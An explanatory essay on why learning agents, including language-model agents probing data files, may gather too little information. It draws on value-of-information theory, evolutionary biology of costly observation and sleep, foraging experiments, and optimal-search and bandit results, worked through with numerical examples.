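# Costly information, under-exploration in learning agents, and the calibration of deployed agents

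## Exploration, its costs, and what counts as too little

Exploration means acting to learn about one's surroundings when another action looks better given what is already known. A bird that tries an unfamiliar bush when a good one is nearby is exploring, and so is a program that opens a file before using it. Exploring takes time, energy or money, so an animal or a machine can do too much of it as well as too little. Researchers who test AI agents built on language models often report that the agents explore too little. One possible reason, from theoretical biology, is that information is sometimes not worth the resources needed to get it. Whether that is the reason here depends a good deal on what "too little" means.

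*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) sets a language model a small programming task. The model gets the name of a data file and a question about its contents, such as which user has the highest score, and must write code that loads the file and finds the answer. The file's name gives only clues to features of its layout, such as whether commas, semicolons or tabs separate the columns and whether there is a row to skip at the top. The model can probe these features first, one at a time, or immediately run code based on its best guess. If the guess is wrong, the file fails to load or the columns come out misaligned. Each probe and each run of code reduces the reward for a correct answer by a fixed factor.

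In the usual vocabulary, the model is an *agent*, and the file and the machinery that runs the code are its *environment*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, fixed or learned, by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. The *reward* is the number that scores what the agent does. Here it is zero for a wrong answer and between zero and one for a right answer, depending on how many probes and runs the agent made first. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first action to the final answer. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible on average, usually by trying actions and adjusting the policy based on the rewards that follow. Murphy surveys these methods in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

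### Two kinds of exploration

Probing the file is *in-episode exploration*, in which the agent gathers information during a task and uses it in the same task. *Training-time exploration* is variety in the behaviour that a learning algorithm tries out while it adjusts the agent. In the simplest method in Murphy's survey, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Ding and colleagues used a method common for language models, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. If every attempt starts with a probe, the algorithm has no attempts without one for comparison, so it cannot learn that guessing without a probe would have scored higher.

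*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for agents that train on many related tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. In its example, a robot chef explores purposefully by opening every cabinet when it enters an unfamiliar kitchen. The tutorial uses a separate term, "meta-exploration", for the trial and error in an outer loop through which the chef learned to open cabinets.

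An agent can do plenty of one kind of exploration and little of the other. In every test case, whatever the prices, the trained agent in the file task probed before it first ran code. It therefore gathered a lot of information within each episode, but through a habit that no longer varied. Conversely, an algorithm might try very different behaviours throughout training and still settle on an agent that never looks at a file. The two kinds are still connected, because training can only reinforce a habit of inspecting files if some training attempts include an inspection.

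The biological result concerns a choice made within an episode. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, modelled an organism that either acts on its present beliefs or makes an observation first, and showed that observing can lower its fitness when observing has a cost. The organism faces the same kind of choice as the agent with the file. Evolution would be the counterpart of the learning algorithm, but the model does not describe how evolution tries out alternatives, so any conclusion about training-time exploration needs a further argument.

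### Three standards for "too little"

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature exploitation" for acting on prior knowledge before acquiring sufficient information about the environment. The difficulty is mainly in deciding how much information is sufficient. Researchers and developers apply at least three standards, often without saying which.

An agent's behavior can be compared with what it would do if inspection had no cost. Suppose that in the file task only the separator is in doubt, the file's name makes a comma 70% likely, and one inspection settles the question. Guessing a comma is right 70% of the time and inspecting is always right, so without that cost the agent would have no reason to guess.

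The measure that Ye and colleagues built comes close to this standard. They list facts about a simulated environment that a competent explorer should be able to discover, such as reachable places and usable objects. They then leave the agent there without a task for up to 100 steps and record the share of the facts it finds. A fact found on step 90 counts for as much as one found on step 2, and a fact that no task will ever call for counts for as much as one that decides the outcome. (They do check separately whether the exploration helps with later tasks.)

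Tests of what an agent knows afterwards raise a similar difficulty. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in text-based games, then quizzed them on where things were, how the rooms connected and which containers were locked. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and scored 50% on the quiz, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, completed 34% and scored 59%. The quiz allows for what each agent had a chance to observe, so the scores don't simply count the facts each agent knew, but task success is clearly not a reliable measure of knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the missing knowledge to a weak tendency to explore unprompted, and they may well be right. But an agent that fetches an apple without finding out whether a box in the next room is locked loses nothing unless a later task involves the box.

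**With all costs counted.** The stricter comparison is with the best policy once every real cost is in the sum. Only an agent that explores less than that policy *under-explores* in the proper sense. It helps to separate two quantities. The *gross value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after an observation rather than before it, ignoring what the observation costs. The *net value* is what remains after subtracting the cost. In the file example the gross value is always 0.30, the difference between being right every time and being right 70% of the time. The net value depends on how much of the reward survives an inspection:

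| Share of reward left after inspecting | Average reward if the agent inspects | Average reward if it guesses | Net value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (inspection is free) | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Suppose an agent guesses without inspecting a file, when inspecting it would leave only 0.6 of the reward. The agent explores too little by the free-information standard, since it would do better to inspect if inspecting were free. It explores exactly the right amount by the standard that counts all the reward lost by inspecting. If inspecting would leave 0.9 of the reward, the same behaviour is too little exploration by both standards. An observer who sees the agent skip the file cannot tell which case applies without knowing how much inspecting reduces the reward.

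Ding and colleagues give a general rule for a simplified version of this choice, in which a prize is in one of several boxes and the agent may check boxes before picking one. The agent should pick once the probability of its favourite box exceeds the fraction of the reward that would remain after a check. This rule is exact when one check is enough to locate the prize, as in the table. With three or more boxes it can lead to too much checking, because the agent may still be unsure after finding a box empty. Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and each check multiplies the reward by 0.55. Under the rule the agent should check first, because 0.50 is below 0.55, but picking at once earns 0.50 on average and checking first earns at most about 0.43. The all-costs standard is the right one for testing the biological explanation, but it is also harder to apply than it looks.

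Part of the difficulty is identifying all the costs of exploration. Ding and colleagues mention fees for using the model, delay and the burden on the user. A less obvious cost is space in the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code warns that this window fills up fast and that performance gets worse as it fills. Reading a file therefore leaves the agent slightly worse at whatever comes next, even when the reading is instant and free.

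The table assumes that a wrong guess earns nothing, but a wrong guess can also do damage, such as corrupting records that other people rely on. If that outcome scores −1, guessing earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so inspection is again the better choice, even when it leaves only 0.6 of the reward.

**What the developer wants.** Developers want different amounts of exploration for different products, and the model makers' guides suggest that they complain about both too little and too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction telling the model to use its tools to find missing details rather than guess. It also warns that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, may gather extensive context without being asked, and suggests ways to limit this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes GPT-5 as thorough by default when gathering context and shows how to reduce this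 to save time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends "retrieval budgets", which are rules for when to stop searching, but its sample instructions also put correctness ahead of saving steps.

The reward that shaped an agent may not match what its developer wants. Murphy points out that an agent can maximise a badly specified reward and still not do what its user wanted. Suppose that training penalised every inspection heavily, while the developer would happily accept ten. An agent that skips the file is then doing the best it can by its reward, but the developer is right to be annoyed. The fault is that training penalised inspection too heavily. This differs from a case where inspection isn't worth the resources it uses, and it needs a different remedy.

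### Calibration and being well informed

The explanation under test also includes a claim about confidence. An agent is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Calibration doesn't measure how much an agent knows. In the file example, an agent that never inspects anything, always bets on the comma and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So is an agent that always inspects and reports 100%, though it knows far more about each file. An agent that probes a little, succeeds 80% of the time and reports 95% is better informed than the agent that never inspects, but worse calibrated.

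Missing information and miscalibration contribute separately to the error of a forecast, and Ding and colleagues give a real example in which a correction reduced only the miscalibration. They asked a model how confident it was in its answers to questions about obscure facts, and found an expected calibration error of 0.618. This figure is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0.618 is very bad. They then fitted a simple correction that maps each stated confidence to the success rate observed at that confidence on a separate set of questions, and the error fell to 0.029. The model had learned no new facts, and without looking anything up it still answered only about 23% of the questions correctly.

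### The explanation as a chain of claims

The proposed explanation is that gathering information takes resources and can therefore leave an agent worse off overall, so learning agents gather too little, which makes their confidence wrong. Each of these three inferences needs its own support.

Gathering information is a net loss only when its cost exceeds its gross value, and determining when that happens requires a theorem or a measurement. In the table, an inspection whose cost is a tenth of the reward is still well worth making.

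The step from there to agents that gather too little information is the most doubtful of the three. If an inspection is a net loss, an agent that skips it is behaving optimally and, by the all-costs standard, does not under-explore. Taken alone, the biological result gives a reason why less exploration can be right. Explaining a shortfall requires something else that makes the agent stop too soon. For example, training might penalize gathering information more heavily than deployment does, or the algorithm might never have tried the inspections that would have been worthwhile. Experiments are needed to show whether a shortfall exists at all, and the file task gives a reason not to assume one, because the agent that probed first every time inspected too much when running code carried little penalty.

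An agent can also lack information and still report the right confidence. The agent that always bets on the comma and reports 70% lacks information about every file it is given, yet its confidence matches how often it is right. Too little exploration produces overconfidence only if something also keeps the agent from lowering its stated probability to account for what it has not checked.

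## When gathering information lowers fitness

Gathering information can leave an agent worse off when the information is costly, even though an ideal chooser never does worse on average by making a free observation before deciding. The mathematician I. J. Good published a short proof of this theorem about free observations in 1967, and McNamara and Dall extended the result to animals in *Information is a fitness enhancing resource* (2010). Field and Bonsall added a cost to McNamara and Dall's framework. The theorem still holds in their model, and their main result follows from it in a few steps.

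### Why free information never hurts on average

Good was answering a puzzle about betting, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined two probabilities that a horse will win, one based only on who is riding it and the other on that fact and many more. The puzzle was why a gambler should prefer the second, since each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that a person who looks at the extra evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses at once. Torsell lists several people who had the idea earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954.

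A small example shows the whole proof. An animal can feed at an unfamiliar place, A, which is worth 1 if it has food and 0 if it doesn't, or at a familiar place, B, which is always worth 0.6. The animal thinks there is a 70% chance that A has food. If it must choose now, it should go to A, for an expected payoff of 0.7. Suppose it can first do a free test, such as sniffing the air, that gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not A has food.

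| Test result | How often it occurs | Chance of food at A after the result | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 62% | 0.903 | A | 0.903 |
| Unfavourable | 38% | 0.368 | B | 0.600 |

Averaged over the two results, the animal that tests expects 0.788. The gross value of the test is therefore 0.088.

The gain cannot be negative, because the chances in the third column, weighted by how often each result occurs, average exactly 0.7. An animal that updates correctly can never expect a test to raise its estimate on average. If it tested and then went to A regardless, it would still earn 0.7 on average. An animal that picks the best action after each result could also go to A every time, so it must do at least as well. All of the gain comes from the 38% of cases in which the animal switches to B, where it expects 0.6 instead of the 0.368 it would expect from A.

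In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms graphs the theorem by plotting the expected payoff of the best action against the chooser's belief. In the feeding example, the graph is flat at 0.6 until the chance of food at A reaches 0.6, and then it climbs. A test moves the animal's belief to one of two points, and the expected payoff with the test lies on the straight line joining them. When the points are on opposite sides of the bend, that line passes above the graph, and the gap is the gross value of the test. If both points are on the same straight stretch, the same action is best after either result, so there is no gap and a free test is worth nothing.

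Pike, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *A general expression for the reproductive value of information*, found a similar pattern when an animal chooses from a continuous range, such as how long to care for its young. The value of information is then proportional to how quickly the animal's behaviour changes with that information.

The proof also needs some assumptions, which Skyrms spells out. Making the observation must not change the thing observed. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The chooser must also update correctly and then take the best action. Pike and colleagues set a similar condition for the biological version, in which information never has negative value if the animal behaves optimally. An animal that misreads a cue or panics at it can end up worse off even when the information is free.

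### Adding a cost

Field and Bonsall write the same argument in terms of *reproductive value*, the expected contribution of an organism to future generations. The world is in one of n possible states, and the organism gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its *prior*, written P for short. Action u has reproductive value Vᵢ(u) if the true state is number i. The organism does not know the state, so the action is worth the average:

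V(u, P) = p₁V₁(u) + p₂V₂(u) + … + pₙVₙ(u)

The organism may then observe something, x, which has probability f(x|i) in state i. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each state:

qᵢ(x) = pᵢ f(x|i) / [p₁ f(x|1) + … + pₙ f(x|n)]

With Q(x) for the whole set of updated probabilities, the value of information is

*I* = average over x of [best V(u, Q(x))] − best V(u, P)

This is the gross value of information. In the feeding example it is 0.788 − 0.700 = 0.088, and by Good's argument it is never below zero.

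Field and Bonsall model the cost of an observation by subtracting an amount *c* from the reproductive value of every action that follows it. The cost might be energy, time or anything else the organism could have used elsewhere. Subtracting the same amount from every action doesn't change which action is best after each observation, but it lowers the average reproductive value by exactly *c*. An observation that was worth 0 when free is now worth −*c*, so the organism does better without it. It would be no worse off if it received the same information for free.

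According to Field and Bonsall, *I* is zero to begin with when the organism could always act as if it had made one particular observation, whatever it really saw, without doing worse in any state of the world. They identify three kinds of situation where this holds. First, only one action may have any reproductive value, as when an animal will certainly die unless it flees. Second, only one observation may be possible, as when predators are absent for now and looking out for them always gives the same result. The third kind, which they consider more realistic, is a mixture of the first two. The organism may be well able to respond to a cue that cannot occur at present, or it may see a cue and be unable to respond adequately, as when an animal notices a predator only after escape has become impossible.

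### How far the result reaches

The list leaves out an ordinary case. Suppose the animal in the feeding example starts out 95% sure of food at A. A favourable test raises this to about 99% and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 83%. Both are above 60%, so the animal goes to A either way. The test therefore has a gross value of zero, and if taking it lowers fitness by *c*, its net value is −*c*. None of the listed situations applies, because both places are worth something, both results can occur and the animal can go to B. The inequality from which Field and Bonsall derive their list does cover this case, because it holds whenever the same action is best after every observation. The test also reduces the animal's uncertainty, so reducing uncertainty does not always raise fitness.

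More importantly, Field and Bonsall's result concerns only observations with a gross value of exactly zero, for which any cost at all is too much. Most observations that an animal or a machine might make have some value. But subtracting *c* works in the same way for these, so they too are a net loss whenever the cost exceeds the gross value. The feeding example gives these figures for different starting beliefs:

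| Prior chance of food at A | Gross value of the test | Net value if it costs 0.05 | Net value if it costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.144 | +0.094 | +0.044 |
| 0.70 | 0.088 | +0.038 | −0.012 |
| 0.80 | 0.032 | −0.018 | −0.068 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.100 |

With the original prior of 0.70, the test is worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.10. Field and Bonsall's conditions do not cover the case in the 0.80 row, where an unfavourable result would change the animal's choice for the better, but by too little to justify even the lower cost. A less accurate test would be worth less, and possibly nothing.

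This is consistent with Good's advice, quoted by Torsell, to make an observation "provided that the cost is negligible". The theorem about costly information is sound, but it shows only that remaining ignorant can lead to higher fitness than gathering information, not how often it does.

*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* simulates competition between two strategies in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One strategy is fixed, and the other adapts to information from its surroundings. When both had a burst size of 15, meaning that each infected cell released 15 new viruses when it broke open, the adaptive strategy drove out the fixed one. The researchers then reduced the adaptive strategy's burst size to represent the burden of gathering information. The adaptive strategy kept its advantage until its burst size fell to between 12 and 13, when it lost and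 eventually vanished. In this model, gathering information therefore lowered fitness once it reduced burst size by more than about a sixth.

### Complex environments and sleep

Field and Bonsall suggest two possible uses for their result in biology, but they don't support either with a measurement of how much gathering information lowers an animal's fitness.

A 2006 review by Thomas Valone examined whether animals update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. By Field and Bonsall's account, all but one of the species in the review behaved consistently with Bayesian predictions in simple environments, but the predictions failed in complex ones. Valone's explanation was that complex environments make it harder or slower to learn how common each kind of resource is. Field and Bonsall propose instead that information may be too costly there, so that the animals are making "a Bayesian decision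 to remain ignorant". They suggest testing this by experiment.

A good test would vary how much an agent loses by sampling and keep the complexity of the environment fixed. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) describes an experiment with wild hummingbirds that did nearly the reverse. The birds fed from patches of 12 artificial flowers. In the simple environment, each patch had either two or five flowers with food. In the complex one, it could have any number from zero to seven. The average was 3.5 in both.

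A bird that has learned the possible totals should tolerate fewer empty flowers as it finds more food, because less can be left, whereas a bird that judges only by the patch in front of it should tolerate more. In the simple environment, six of the seven birds tolerated fewer as they found more food, and the trend was statistically significant in four of them. In the complex environment, two birds tolerated significantly fewer and three tolerated significantly more.

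These results seem to fit the learning explanation better than the cost explanation. Probing a flower presumably took about the same effort in both environments, but the environments differed in how much there was to learn. The three birds with the second pattern apparently kept using what they found in each patch, so they had not chosen to remain ignorant. However, keeping track of eight kinds of patch may itself be a burden, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that burden from slow learning.

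A study that Valone describes also suggests that time matters. Each day, 24 captive degus (small rodents) fed from a richer and a poorer patch that stayed in the same places. For the first four days they treated the two alike. From day 5 to day 16 they favoured the richer patch but left too much food in it, as a Bayesian forager with incomplete knowledge would. From day 17 they exploited both as if fully informed. The patches and the daily amounts of food had not changed, so a change in the cost of information is unlikely to explain the shift in behaviour.

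Animals can sometimes cope with complex environments. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, had mice run between two spouts where sugar water became scarcer the longer they stayed. The researchers varied how unpredictable the reward timing was. In the highly variable conditions, a two-level Bayesian model best explained when the mice left. This model tracks both the chance variation in rewards and possible changes in the environment as a whole. But the mice learned about the rewards while feeding, with a tone to mark each one, and did not have to give up anything extra to get information. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would do if they had to.

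The cost of collecting information is also sometimes confused with the cost of learning from it. Valone lists Field and Bonsall among critics who think Bayesian inference may be too demanding for animals in complex environments. In their model, though, only collecting the observation has a cost, and the organism then applies Bayes' rule perfectly at no further cost. Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) examined the cost of learning in *Trust your gut*. They compared a full Bayesian learner with a forager that goes only by its current energy reserves, and found that the simple forager often does almost as well. Bayesian learning had a strong advantage only when the food supply fluctuated very strongly and reasonably often. In other conditions, even a small cost of learning could outweigh the benefit.

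**Sleep.** Field and Bonsall also suggest that animals may have evolved to be less responsive to their surroundings during sleep before sleep took on its vital functions. This unresponsiveness looks dangerous, and the usual explanation is that some vital function requires it. But if an animal is certain that it should be inactive for now, watching its surroundings uses resources and cannot change what it does, so it should stop. Vital functions could have evolved later to take advantage of the quiet period.

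Much depends on what "certain" means. Suppose a predator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming, and an alert animal would always escape while an unresponsive one would always die. If the animal's reproductive value is 1, watching saves an expected 0.001. The animal should stop watching only if watching otherwise reduces its reproductive value by more than that, which has to be measured.

Field and Bonsall (2018), in *The evolution of sleep is inevitable in a periodic world*, returned to the subject with a model of population growth. They compared constant activity with activity that rises and falls around the same average. Whenever birth or death rates vary in regular cycles, some pattern of rising and falling activity gives faster growth than constant activity. The result supports a benefit from periods of inactivity, but the model does not include responsiveness. For that part of sleep, they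 rely on the earlier result about information. They argue that the risk of predation falls to zero when activity is lowest, so the animal has nothing to watch for.

The paper's equations complicate this argument. In the basic case of an exposed sleeping place, activity at time t is 1 + cos t, and the death rate is proportional to (1 + cos t)(1 − cos t). The death rate is therefore zero when activity is lowest, but it is also zero when activity is highest, so by the same reasoning the animal should be just as unresponsive then.

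Great frigatebirds, which Field and Bonsall cite, are also awkward for the argument. The birds sleep very little during periods when predation is practically zero, and Field and Bonsall take this as a sign that animals need less sleep in constant conditions. But an animal with no predators to watch for should be especially able to sleep, although the birds may need to stay alert for other reasons, such as finding food. Fraigne, Torontali and Pressey (2026), in *Looking back*, still call the evolutionary purpose of sleep "an enduring biological mystery".

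### When the typical look finds nothing

Field and Bonsall also give an argument that applies even when information has no cost. Many biologists doubt that animals calculate with Bayes' rule, and suspect that they follow rules of thumb that come from their ancestors' experience, their own, or both. An animal's own experience consists mostly of typical outcomes. If the gains from information are very unequal, the typical gain may be quite different from the average.

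Suppose an animal has familiar food worth 0.6 and passes an unfamiliar bush, which has a 2% chance of holding food worth 10 and otherwise holds nothing. Without looking, the animal should eat the familiar food, since the bush is worth only 0.2 on average. If it could look for free, it would have a 2% chance of getting 10 instead of 0.6, for an average gain of 0.02 × 9.4 = 0.188, or nearly a third of the value of the familiar meal. But it would find nothing in 98 looks out of 100, and about two animals in three would find nothing in 20 looks. An animal that judged looking by its usual result would give up, and would forgo an average of 0.188 at every such bush it passed from then on.

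This animal under-explores even after all costs are counted, which the argument from cost cannot explain. The paper's remarks about skewed gains are therefore more promising than its theorem for explaining why a learning agent explores too little. But those remarks depend on how the agent learns, which Field and Bonsall do not model.

They also put the point too strongly. They write that typical gains may be negative with a skewed distribution, and that collecting information will then not benefit an organism that follows a rule of thumb, even when the information is free. The problem is that they measure the gain as the best expected payoff after the observation minus the best expected payoff before it. In the first feeding example, an unfavourable test lowers the best expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.6, which counts as a gain of −0.1. But without the test, the animal would have gone to A,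 where the chance of food was only 0.368 given what the test would have revealed. The test therefore improved its chance of food by 0.232.

Measured this way, a free observation never has a negative gain for an animal that responds to it correctly. The typical look can be useless, as with the bushes, but not harmful. An animal might still blame the look for the bad news and avoid looking in future, but that would be a further flaw in its rule of thumb, and the claim that animals do this would need separate evidence.

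The skew matters less when the rule draws on more experience. A single animal that gives up after 20 fruitless looks never gets the evidence that would correct it. This resembles the hot stove effect, where a learner avoids an option after one bad result and never finds out that the result was unlucky. If animals kept looking, fewer than 2 in 100 would still have found nothing after 200 looks. A rule inherited from many ancestors draws on far more than 200 looks, including those of the few ancestors that found the food worth 10 and therefore left more descendants.

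## How much exploration is optimal when information costs something

When information is costly, the best policy is usually to gather some of it and then stop. Economists and statisticians have worked out when to stop in several standard problems. They have also identified mistakes that make an agent stop too soon, such as planning too few steps ahead or starting from a wrong belief.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

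A test that is too weak to change a decision is worthless, even if a stronger test would be valuable. In the earlier example, an animal chooses between an unfamiliar place, A, with a 70% chance of food worth 1, and a familiar place, B, worth 0.6. A test that is right 80% of the time has a gross value of 0.088. Less accurate tests are worth less, and the value reaches zero at an accuracy of about 61%. Between 50% and that point, even an unfavourable result leaves the chance of food at A above 0.6, so the animal goes to A whatever the result.

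The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a more general result in 1984. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero, meaning that its value per unit approaches zero as the amount does. If every unit has a fixed price, however low, buying a small enough amount is therefore a net loss.

This can happen even when the agent adjusts its action to every scrap of evidence. Suppose a forecaster must name a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the penalty is the square of the error. Without information the best forecast is 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25. A test that is right with probability 0.5 + t moves the best forecast to 0.5 + t or 0.5 − t, and reduces the average penalty by t². If the test costs 0.1 × t, the figures are:

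| Accuracy of the test | Gross value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.03 | +0.06 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.20 |

A forecaster should buy the perfect test if tests of every accuracy are for sale, but should buy none if the only tests available are less than 60% accurate. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, note that buyers will therefore avoid small quantities of information, and that demand will jump when the price changes. In this example, demand drops from a perfect test to no test once the price passes 0.5 × t.

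Chade and Schlee also set out what the theorem needs. The original version has finitely many states of the world and finitely many test results. The chance of each result must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. And as the amount shrinks to zero, the best actions after the different results must all approach the same action, so that a tiny change in belief never calls for a big change in behaviour. They extend the theorem to infinitely many states and results, and give several kinds of case in which it fails:

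- The agent starts out indifferent. If the animal gives A a 60% chance of food, both places look equally good, so even a 55% test can tip the choice and has a gross value of 0.024.
- A small amount of information means a small chance of a conclusive answer. Such a test usually reveals nothing, but it changes beliefs a lot when it works.
- The amount of information is the number of independent readings with normally distributed errors. If one treats this number as a continuous quantity, the first fraction of a reading separates the possible states very quickly.

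In the third case, the theorem can apply if a reading equals the true state times the amount of information, plus noise, but its conditions fail if the state is multiplied by the *square root* of the amount instead and the noise is the same. Chade and Schlee admit that "we know precious little about how to choose functional forms", but they still think increasing returns to information are hard to rule out in general. They also show that relabelling the units doesn't help, because the cost has to be relabelled too.

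Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets the opposite result by measuring the quantity of information differently. He measures an observation's size by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the agent gets the most useful observation of each size, the first small amount of information always has a positive marginal value, provided that the agent has at least two actions worth considering. If the agent gets the least useful one instead, the marginal value is almost always zero.

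When the animal has a 70% chance of finding food at A, a test that is 60% accurate reduces entropy by about 0.024 bits and is worth nothing. A conclusive test that works only 2.8% of the time reduces entropy by the same amount, but it is worth about 0.005. So the zero in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem depends partly on which observations are available, and an agent that can choose what to observe may be able to avoid it.

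### When one test is worthless and several are not

The theorem doesn't make a long search a mistake, but it can trip up an agent that judges a search by its first step. Suppose that each test of A is right 60% of the time, that repeated tests err independently, and that each costs 0.008. One test has a gross value of zero, since even an unfavourable result leaves a 60.9% chance of food at A. Two tests give these possibilities:

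| Results | How often they occur | Chance of food at A | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 30% | 0.840 | A |
| One of each | 48% | 0.700 | A |
| Both unfavourable | 22% | 0.509 | B |

After two unfavourable results, the animal chooses B and gets 0.6 instead of an expected 0.509. This happens 22% of the time, so the two tests together are worth 0.020 before costs. Taking both at the outset costs 0.016, which leaves a net gain of 0.004. The animal does better to take the second test only if the first is unfavourable, because after a favourable result one more test cannot change its choice. The expected cost then falls to about 0.012, and the net gain rises to about 0.008.

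An agent that evaluates tests one at a time runs none, because the first test has a gross value of 0 and a cost of 0.008. If it already had an unfavourable first result, it would run the second test, which would then be worth 0.043, but it never runs the first test to get that result.

This plan is best only if the animal is limited to two tests. With no limit, it should keep testing until favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by two, or unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by four. This takes about seven tests on average and yields a net gain of about 0.020. The agent that evaluates one test at a time still runs none, so it now forgoes 0.020 rather than 0.008. It has the right belief about A and the right cost for a test, but it fails to look more than one test ahead.

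### Searching among boxes

An agent can sometimes explore optimally by looking only one step ahead. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward, independent of the others, and Pandora knows the odds for each box. She pays a fee for every box she opens, and at the end she keeps only the best reward she has found.

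Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price*, z. This is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If boxes open without delay, z satisfies

fee = average of max(reward − z, 0)

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, then the next highest, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. A higher fee lowers the reservation price, so she stops sooner. For an unlimited supply of identical boxes, with rewards between 0 and 1 all equally likely, the rule gives:

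| Fee per box | Reservation price | Average number of boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Each time the fee quadruples, the optimal amount of search halves. Suppose Pandora believes the fee is 0.08 when it is really 0.02. She accepts any reward above 0.6, opens half as many boxes as she should, and nets 0.75 on average instead of 0.80. She under-explores because she overestimates the fee.

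It can be best to start a search with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega's reservation price is higher (about 58, against 56) because a saving of 240 would end the search, and if omega saves nothing, the company can still develop alpha.

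A box's reservation price depends only on what Pandora would gain by opening that box and then stopping. This works because opening a box reveals its full contents and nothing about the others, so it never makes another box more worth opening. The tests of A are different because each gives weak evidence about the same thing, and it takes several to change a decision.

Weitzman warns that his rule doesn't generalise easily. It assumes, for instance, that Pandora must open a box before she can take its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, lets the searcher take a box unopened, as an agent does when it acts on a guess about a file it hasn't read. The searcher saves the fee but may get less than expected. Allowing this can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best point to stop.

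### Settling for the worse option

In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and learns about each only by trying it. To learn about the others, it must pass up the option that currently looks best. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved the version in which the options are independent and each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. His solution gives each option a number, the *Gittins index*, and the agent always picks the option with the highest index. An option's index is the sure payoff per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option first, while being free to switch to the sure payoff later.

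Suppose an option has a 20% chance of paying 1 in every round and otherwise always pays nothing, so one trial reveals which is true. If each round counts 90% as much as the last, the option's Gittins index is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.71. The agent should therefore try it before settling for an alternative that always pays 0.5, even though the option's average payoff is only 0.2. If each round counts only 50% as much as the last, the index is about 0.33 and the agent should take the sure 0.5 immediately. An agent that assumes 50% when the true figure is 90% never tries the option, and its expected total discounted payoff is 5.0 instead of 5.6.

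An agent that plans perfectly can still settle permanently on the worse option. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the bandit problem to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises Rothschild's result as showing that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand.

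An agent that explores optimally can still permanently abandon the better option. Suppose option A pays 1 in either 80% or 20% of rounds, each equally likely at the start, and option B always pays 0.5. If each round counts 90% as much as the last, the best policy is to play A until failures outnumber successes by two, then switch to B. The switch is permanent because playing B gives no information about A. If A is the better option, the agent abandons it with probability 1 in 16. If each round counts 99% as much as the last, the agent should wait until failures lead by three, which lowers that probability to 1 in 64. Giving up on A is still the right choice in both cases, because further trials at that point would lose more on average than they gain.

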